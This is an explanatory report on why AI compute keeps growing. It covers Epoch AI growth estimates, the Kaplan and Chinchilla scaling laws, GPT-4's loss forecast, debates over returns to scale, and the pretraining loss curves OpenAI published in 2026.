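# Why AI Compute Keeps Growing: Great-Power Competition, Scaling Laws and Inference

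## What AI compute is and how fast it is growing

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, which work together by the thousand in data centres. The largest data centres draw nearly as much electricity as a million American homes. The compute used to train AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps large public databases on the subject. Forecasts of AI progress usually assume that this growth will continue. That would require companies and governments to keep buying more computing power each year than the year before, and analysts disagree about why they do so.

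### How compute is counted

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that "compute" can mean either a number of calculations or the hardware that performs them, and each sense has its own unit.

AI computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it took, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s running at peak speed would finish it in about a month, but real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

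The usual unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides a chip's peak 8-bit performance by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak performance of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on specification sheets, but memory, networking and software also affect how much work a chip gets through, so two fleets with the same total can perform quite differently. The database also counts chips on delivery, so its totals include some that are not yet installed.

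### Training, research and inference

Training compute produces a model. In pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous body of examples to predict the next token (a piece of text, often part of a word). Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. Research compute goes to experiments and trial runs that never become a released model. Inference compute runs a finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip.

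These uses overlap. Kumar and Manning (2025) point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that developers also run their own models in-house to automate research and generate synthetic training data. Both count as inference, though their purpose is to build the next model.

Outsiders know little about how AI compute is divided between training and other uses. Following a 2024 analysis by Dean, Kumar and Manning assigned 40% of AI compute in 2025 to training released models and 60% to everything else. They also noted that Epoch AI's GATE model had put training at 90% in 2024. Because these estimates differ so much, total chip sales alone cannot show whether compute is growing because of a race to train bigger models or a boom in customers.

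### The growth rates

Three of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026. The rate for the installed stock comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter essay from May.

| What grows | Growth per year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× since 2020 | FLOP per training run, for the largest language models |
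| New computing power | 2.5× since 2024 | Combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter |
| Installed stock | About 3× in 2025 | Combined speed of all AI chips in the world, old and new |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× since 2023 | Peak chip speed that the average dollar buys |

The estimated growth rate of training compute has a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year, and training compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. The estimate is least reliable for the most recent period, because Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

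Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, at roughly six times a year, as buyers rushed for the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, enters the sales figures.

Sales and the installed base grow at different rates because sales measure the computing power added each year, while the installed base is the total accumulated so far. If the installed base tripled in 2025, the chips added that year had twice the combined speed of all earlier ones. That was possible because the installed base was still small after the surge. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the installed base will eventually grow at the same rate. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16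 million of these were in operation, depending on how long installation takes.

To measure performance per dollar, Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. The estimated growth rate of 49% a year has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower long-run pace, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. The 49% figure may therefore slightly overstate future growth, since the period it covers ends just after a change of chip generation.

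### Spending and performance per dollar

The compute that a buyer gets equals the money spent times the performance that each dollar buys. Growth factors therefore multiply:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

The usual proxy for spending is the capital expenditure of the hyperscalers, the companies that operate the largest cloud data centres. This is their spending on long-lived assets, mainly chips and buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, combined capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Multiplying spending growth of 1.7 by performance-per-dollar growth of 1.49 gives about 2.5, the growth rate of chip sales. On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add, spending accounts for 57% of the growth and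 performance per dollar for 43%.

The match looks closer than the data can support, because the 70% covers everything that five companies built or bought, whether or not it had to do with AI, while the 49% covers only chips but includes other buyers. Epoch AI's list of quarterly purchases allows a more direct check. The purchases add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. Spending was the larger factor over those two years, with chip spending growing about fivefold and performance per dollar growing by a factor of about 2.3. In 2025 alone, however, performance per dollar rose 91% and spending only 63%, because Blackwell chips took over the market.

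Spending plays a larger role in the growth of the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, their compute has been growing fivefold a year and their cost 3.5-fold. Cheaper computation accounts for only the remaining factor of about 1.4.

If budgets had stayed flat since 2023, better chips would still have increased the computing power buyers could get by about 50% each year. The rest of the growth came from higher spending. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned around $650 billion in capital spending for 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025. That is a rise of 81%. Explaining the growth of compute therefore mostly means explaining why these buyers raise their budgets every year.

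### Why training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips

Training compute has grown fivefold a year while the world's stock of chips has roughly tripled. Such a gap can persist only while developers have slack to use up. The size of a run is a product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × fraction of peak achieved × duration

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, but runs much longer than a year look unlikely under current conditions. The fraction of peak performance that chips achieve cannot exceed one, and it has risen by only about 10% a year among the 22 models for which Epoch AI has estimates. The remaining sources of growth are more chips and faster chips, which a developer can get only from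 the world's stock. A developer can raise its share of that stock for a while, and it can use a larger share of its own chips for a single run. Once both shares stop rising, its training compute can grow no faster than the stock.

A single training run is still some way from that point. Grok 4's took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far below 1% of what the chips in operation at the end of 2025 could perform in a year. A developer's whole fleet, which also has to serve customers and run experiments, is closer. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that together hold a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would hold about 80%. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to multiply its spending by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7, every year. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion,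 almost 1% of world output, so three years of such growth would bring it to nearly a fifth of today's output.

Manufacturing capacity also limits how fast AI compute can grow. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory those chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Production expands only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers, as Epoch AI explains, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Extra spending can raise chip prices well before it increases supply.

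### Business as usual and the three incentives

In AI forecasts, "business as usual" assumes that present incentives continue, with no deliberate slowdown, war or financial collapse. Forecasters often quantify it by extending a trend. In 2024 Epoch AI recommended a baseline in which training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to slow AI development, uses a similar idea, "full speed", for the path of a lab that keeps its usual allocation of compute and faces no regulation. But growth could slow even if incentives stayed the same, for example if chip supply could not keep up with demand.

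Rivalry is one incentive that could sustain the spending. A firm or state that expects a lasting advantage from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) first has reason to buy chips because its rivals are buying them, even if the commercial return is doubtful. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Scaling laws are another reason AI compute keeps growing. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data or training compute. Developers can use them to estimate how much a larger run will reduce that error before paying for the run.

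The remaining incentive concerns inference. As models from different suppliers become cheaper and more alike (commoditisation), developers compete on price, customers use the models more, and the companies need more chips to run them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to ten a year. But a lower price raises revenue only if use grows faster than the price falls, so this incentive depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices.

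Inference compute can also rise for two reasons. One is inference scaling, which means using more compute on each answer to improve it, for instance by letting a model write out intermediate steps before it replies. The other is growth in serving volume, the total number of tokens that a model processes and produces for its users. Serving volume rises when more people use the model or give it longer material to work through, even if the answers get no better. Longer reasoning also adds tokens, so the two overlap in the totals. But buyers pay for inference scaling to get a more capable system, as they do for a bigger training run, while serving volume grows with demand for existing systems.

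In an Epoch AI estimate of the world's serving capacity, an ordinary request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A request from an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, can have 128,000 tokens of input, sixteen times as many, for the same amount of output.

By June 2026, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Supply has still grown faster than raw compute. An entry from November in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Counting H100-equivalents therefore understates how fast that capacity is growing.

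## The scaling-law experiments behind GPT-3 and GPT-4

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the research lab OpenAI. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to its technology. Two years earlier Microsoft had refused to supply the computers for an OpenAI project on the video game Dota 2, because the cost made it a "non-starter", as one executive wrote. The technology news site GeekWire traced the change of mind through emails and testimony in court filings. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had also found OpenAI's work on large language models more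 promising than other approaches. Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, disagreed and wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI.

Microsoft therefore invested the first billion dollars because it feared a rival and had made a judgement about research. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Nadella recalled that "the scaling laws paper" had drawn him in. He may have meant OpenAI's own paper, which appeared in January 2020, six months after the deal. OpenAI may have shared early results, but the paper more likely influenced the much larger investments that came later.

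### OpenAI's experiments of 2020

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. They trained many sizes, from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), not counting the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

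The researchers judged each model by its loss. They took the probability that the model had given to each token in a test text, based on the tokens before it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

Loss turned out to follow power laws, which means that multiplying an input by some factor always multiplied the loss by the same factor:

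L ∝ N^−0.076  L ∝ D^−0.095  L ∝ C^−0.050

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, split optimally between parameters and tokens. Each law holds as long as the other inputs are not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the compute lowers it by about 3.4%.

Those are small gains, but the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The design of the network also mattered surprisingly little. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only about 3%. A lab could therefore lower the loss by buying chips, without waiting for a better network design.

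The paper also gave a simple way to estimate what a run would take. Passing one token through a model costs about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs twice as much again. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6ND

OpenAI's GPT-3, released later in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

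"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending a larger compute budget mostly on a bigger model. It found that model size should grow with compute C as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27, so a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about five times larger and train it on about twice the text. Developers did roughly that. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion, were both larger than GPT-3 but trained on about as much text.

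Kaplan and colleagues noted that if data grew that slowly, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed, so at least one of the laws had to fail. They estimated that the two predictions would cross at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3's training compute was already within a factor of three of that estimate.

### Chinchilla and the case for more data

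Two years later, a DeepMind team found that the recipe was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for four lengths of time and found which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses.

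| Method | Model size grows as | Data grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along the training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Best size at nine fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

Kaplan's exponents imply that with 100 times the compute, a model should be 29 times as large and trained on 3.5 times as much data, while the DeepMind results imply that both should grow about tenfold.

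To test this, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. It had a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and was trained on more than four times the text, 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on all but four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection. The comparison has two weaknesses: Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and the test included only two large training runs. But a model a quarter of the size would hardly have done better on so many tasks if the old way of dividing compute between parameters and text had been right.

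Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier result partly on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model and should decline over the whole length of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for all their runs, so readings taken partway through made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Most of their models were also very small, and the relation between compute and the best model size curves slightly as models grow.

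*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) suggests that most of the disagreement can arise from how parameters are counted, without any difference in how the models learn. It used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range, then left out the embeddings, as Kaplan had. The best-fitting exponent was close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the simulated models obeyed Chinchilla's law. Embeddings make up much of a small model, about half of its parameters when the rest number 10 million. Leaving them out makes small models look even smaller, so model size seems to grow faster with compute than it really does.

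The new recipe did not reduce demand for compute. DeepMind estimated that a trillion-parameter model would be optimal only for a training run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 221 times the compute used for Gopher, with 21 trillion tokens of text. The recipe also made models cheaper to serve, because a model with a quarter of the parameters needs about a quarter of the compute per token. Kaplan and colleagues had already calculated that a model could be 40% smaller than the optimal size for only 20% more training compute. A developer that expects many users has reason to train an even smaller model for longer.

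### The formula and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula became the standard description of how loss depends on scale:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

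Those constants did not agree with the rest of the paper. They implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, used about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data by reading the position and colour of each point in one of the paper's charts. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of those points and got

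L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The refitted version implies about 20 tokens per parameter, so the three methods agree. Two mistakes had caused the earlier disagreement. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. One of the lead DeepMind authors confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over data points instead of adding them up. The early stop also made the error margins implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that margins that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs.

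The corrected formula shows what a much larger run buys. The table starts from Chinchilla and multiplies both parameters and data by ten.

| | Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens, D | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training compute, 6ND | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ideal predictor, E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Model-size term | 0.0815 | 0.0366 |
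| Data term | 0.0752 | 0.0324 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9739 | 1.8862 |

A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 4.4%, which raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from 13.9% to 15.2%. DeepMind's unrounded constants give a drop of 6.0%, so the size of the gain depends somewhat on the fit. Kaplan's law would have predicted a drop of 21%, because it doesn't include a minimum loss.

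The same improvement is proportionally much larger when measured from the floor. The reducible loss, the part above E, falls by 56%, from 0.157 to 0.069. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that the distance from such a floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could significantly improve quality.

Extrapolating from a scaling law is riskier than its simple formula makes it seem. *Skaling* (2026) reports tests in which the Chinchilla formula's errors were three to seven times larger for distant extrapolations than within the range of the fitted runs. A newer formula, in which model size and data interact, was much more accurate in one of those tests but only slightly more accurate in another.

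### Predicting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used a scaling law on a real product. It trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, none of them with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It measured their loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. It then fitted a curve with one input,

L(C) = aC^b + c

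where b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The formula needs no separate terms for size and data as long as the recipe for dividing compute between them stays the same. Extending the curve to GPT-4's compute gave a forecast of its final loss, and the finished model landed almost exactly on it.

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's compute, citing competition and safety. Outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make the largest of the small runs about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Ten runs of that size would have used 0.1% of GPT-4's compute.

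Predicting a large model's loss from smaller runs matters because a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once. If it had to find the right settings at full scale, every mistake would cost as much as the model itself. With a reliable scaling curve, it can compare training methods on small models and use the best one for the large run. If the large run's loss goes above the forecast, engineers know early that something is wrong.

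OpenAI made its GPT-4 forecast shortly after the training run had started, so it cannot have used the forecast to decide whether to buy the chips. The forecast tested a method that could guide later purchases. Anthropic now has a team for such work. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, explained in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that the team passes useful results to the people who plan the big training runs, to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute.

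Nobody knows why the scaling laws hold. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for them, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still called the reason unclear. A buyer who relies on the laws is betting that the pattern will continue through another tenfold or hundredfold increase in scale. Past success makes this a reasonable bet, but no theory predicts where the pattern will stop.

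### What Microsoft paid for next

According to GeekWire, Microsoft later made larger investments, committing up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. GeekWire also reported that a 2021 paper by Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft and Mark Sellke of Harvard helped convince Nadella to spend billions more on AI infrastructure. The paper gave a mathematical argument for why models need very large numbers of parameters, which supported the same conclusion as the scaling-law experiments.

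Microsoft also wanted evidence of sales, since a falling loss curve could show that larger models would predict text better but not that anyone would pay for them. In 2022 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify the next investment, according to notes taken by Mira Murati, then a vice president there. Talks about the $10 billion began that summer, before ChatGPT existed as a product.

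GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, so each model used roughly 70 times as much compute as the one before. This growth fits well with the incentive that scaling laws gave developers to train with more compute. The funding record is more mixed, with rivalry prominent in 2019 and revenue prominent by 2022.

### Lower loss and useful capability

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek described scaling laws as a guide to "both research and investment by AI labs" and wrote that they let researchers estimate how much AI capabilities will improve with more compute. But the laws predict only the loss, and Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether a lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks.

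Loss and benchmark performance can be only loosely related, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3%, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. It still did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

OpenAI tried to predict GPT-4's capability directly by extrapolating its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. For problems where OpenAI could measure the success rate, the average logarithm of that rate followed a power law in compute. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than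 expected on the easiest group.

Extrapolating from small models works only on problems they can sometimes solve. If they never succeed, there is no success rate to extrapolate, and buyers may care most about the abilities that only large models have. Some trends also change direction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

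The results on human exams were just as uneven. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, up from around the 10th for GPT-3.5. On two Advanced Placement English exams, both models scored 2 out of 5. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) called for designing tests whose scores can be predicted from scale, which suggests that capabilities were still much harder to predict than loss.

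### From logarithmic returns to exponential spending

Altman made the economic case for scaling in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. His first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. The second is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. The third is that the socioeconomic value of each further step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

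The argument is valid if value rises fast enough, and an example shows how fast that is. Suppose each tenfold increase in the budget raises intelligence by one step, and a $1 billion model earns its developer $5 billion. The table gives the earnings of larger models, in billions of dollars, under three assumptions about what a step is worth.

| Effect of one step on earnings | $1bn budget | $10bn budget | $100bn budget | $1,000bn budget |
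|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $5 billion | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Multiplies them by 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| Multiplies them by 20 | 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

If each step adds a fixed amount, the developer should stop at $1 billion, because the next step costs $9 billion more and brings in only $5 billion. If each step multiplies earnings by five, it should stop at $100 billion, because the next step costs $900 billion more and brings in only $500 billion more. Even exponential growth in value therefore justifies ever-larger budgets only if earnings grow at least tenfold with each tenfold increase in the budget. Super-exponential growth would eventually meet that condition, because the multiplier keeps rising.

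The philosopher Toby Ord interpreted the same curves much more pessimistically in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He defined accuracy as one divided by the loss, so with Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Lowering the loss from 6 to 3 in OpenAI's experiments had taken a million times more compute. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the next halving would take another factor of a million. He argued that better algorithms do not change the exponent, because they only reduce the compute needed by a constant factor.

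The million-fold figure is correct for Kaplan's law, but it makes scaling look worse than the Chinchilla formula does. Most of Chinchilla's loss comes from the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the reducible part falls as C^−0.18, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute. The irreducible part would also produce a bend like the one in DeepMind's loss curve, which Ord took as a sign of even poorer returns. Returns still diminish steeply, since halving the reducible loss three times would take more than 100,000 times the compute.

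Altman's first observation follows from the Chinchilla formula if one measures intelligence as the negative logarithm of the reducible loss, because every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount of intelligence. But Altman did not define a unit, and another unit would make the returns look better or worse for the same models. A buyer needs to know how earnings grow with spending, which loss curves don't show.

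Ord and Altman disagree less on this point than their tone suggests. Ord accepts that financial returns could scale much better than technical measures of quality. If they grew faster than spending, he writes, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. The whole argument therefore depends on the third observation, which Altman supports with imagined examples, such as a million AI software engineers, instead of data. The observation could be true if most of the value arrives at once, when a model becomes good enough. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem which a $100 query cannot.

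Value to society also differs from revenue for the developer. If the price of a given level of intelligence falls tenfold a year, customers get most of the benefit, and a developer has little time to earn back what it spent on training. Ord's condition for continued scaling is therefore stricter than Altman's. It requires each generation of models to earn enough profit to pay for the next training run. As long as that happens, spending can keep growing until power, chips or training data run short.

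## GPT-4.5 and the loss curves published in 2026

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, according to employees who had tried it. Days later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own lab, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall". In December Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because compute kept growing but there was only one internet to train on. If he was right, scaling laws would soon no longer justify paying for ever-larger training runs.

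OpenAI released Orion, its largest model so far, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder who had left, wrote that it had taken about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and that everything was a little better in ways that were hard to point to. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. In April OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July, because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks.

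Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, made GPT-4.5's big training run look like poor value. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4.5 a score of 137 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The first GPT-4 scores 126, so GPT-4.5 was a real advance, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier, scores 141. The error ranges overlap, at 131 to 139 for GPT-4.5 and 136 to 143 for o3-mini. However, GPT-4.5 cost so much more to run that it would have looked like poor value even if the two had tied.

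### OpenAI's loss curve

For 21 months after GPT-4.5, outsiders could only guess whether larger runs were still lowering the loss. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that this would help competitors, but he wanted developers to agree on shared safety measures, which could include limits on loss.

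The chart gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%.

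Most of the recent improvement came within a few months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, joined at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability rose by about 2% of its value each year at the earlier rate and by about 17% at the later rate. METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

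Improvement was much slower than 0.022 a year for part of this period. GPT-4 was 0.08 better than GPT-3.5, but o3, released two years later, was only about 0.008 better than GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observed that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception, at about 0.876. The reports of late 2024 were therefore right that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, but wrong if they meant it had reached a permanent limit.

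GPT-4.5 also allows a rough check of the scaling law. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute should remove about a third of the reducible loss. Since a later model reached 0.76 on the same code, at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss was reducible, and a third of that is 0.05. GPT-4.5's loss was only 0.034 below GPT-4's, so the run seems to have gained less than the law predicts. The comparison is crude because the constants come from ordinary text instead of code, and better training data may have lowered the irreducible loss since GPT-4. Still, the larger run lowered the loss at a time when OpenAI's other models were barely improving on it.

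### Possible reasons for the break in 2026

A change of tokenizer could account for some of the pattern, because loss is an average per token and so depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. The flat stretch after GPT-4 could therefore hide some progress. But the switch came in 2024, so it cannot explain a sudden fall in 2026.

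Toby Ord, who had argued that scaling gives poor returns, worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI called the amount of held-out data small. The choice of code also matters, because a developer that puts more code into its training data will get a lower loss on code, even if the model becomes no better at predicting anything else.

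The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed a less dramatic explanation and criticised METR's analysis for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once it fixed the problem, it could use all the accumulated improvements and chips at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as the combined result of two years of research. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. The next big improvement came five or six months later, long enough for another large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months.

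If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is a one-time recovery, and the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. If OpenAI has instead found a faster way to improve pretraining, the steep fall could continue. There is not yet enough data to tell which explanation is correct. The fast period had lasted only nine months when OpenAI published, and METR's fit excluded the newest model, which OpenAI had not released. There are also fewer independent pretraining runs than models on the chart. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, which suggests that they share a base model or started from very similar ones.

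The chart also plots loss against dates, though compute would be more useful to a buyer of chips. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes textbooks on language models, took the curve as proof that pretraining still works but asked for the same plot against training FLOP. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

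### Models with equal loss and different abilities

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reported that it runs from Claude 1 to unreleased internal models. Each company uses its own data and code to measure loss, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights.

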